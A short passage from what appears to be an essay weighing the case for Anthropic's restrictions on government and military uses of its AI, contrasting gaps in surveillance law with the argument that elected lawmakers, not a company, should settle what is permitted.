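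Defenders of Anthropic's restrictions can also point to gaps in the law. Congress allowed agencies to buy Americans' personal data before AI could combine it so easily, and Slotkin says that "Congress is behind" on military AI. Officials can also be wrong about what is lawful. In 2004, the Justice Department's own lawyers concluded that officials had been wrong to treat part of the NSA's surveillance as lawful.

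But a gap in the law doesn't give a company authority to fill it for everyone, and Congress may have left it deliberately. This reply also loses force once Congress acts. If the Senate committee's wording becomes law, a developer that won't supply a weapon that complies with it will be refusing something elected representatives have considered and allowed.
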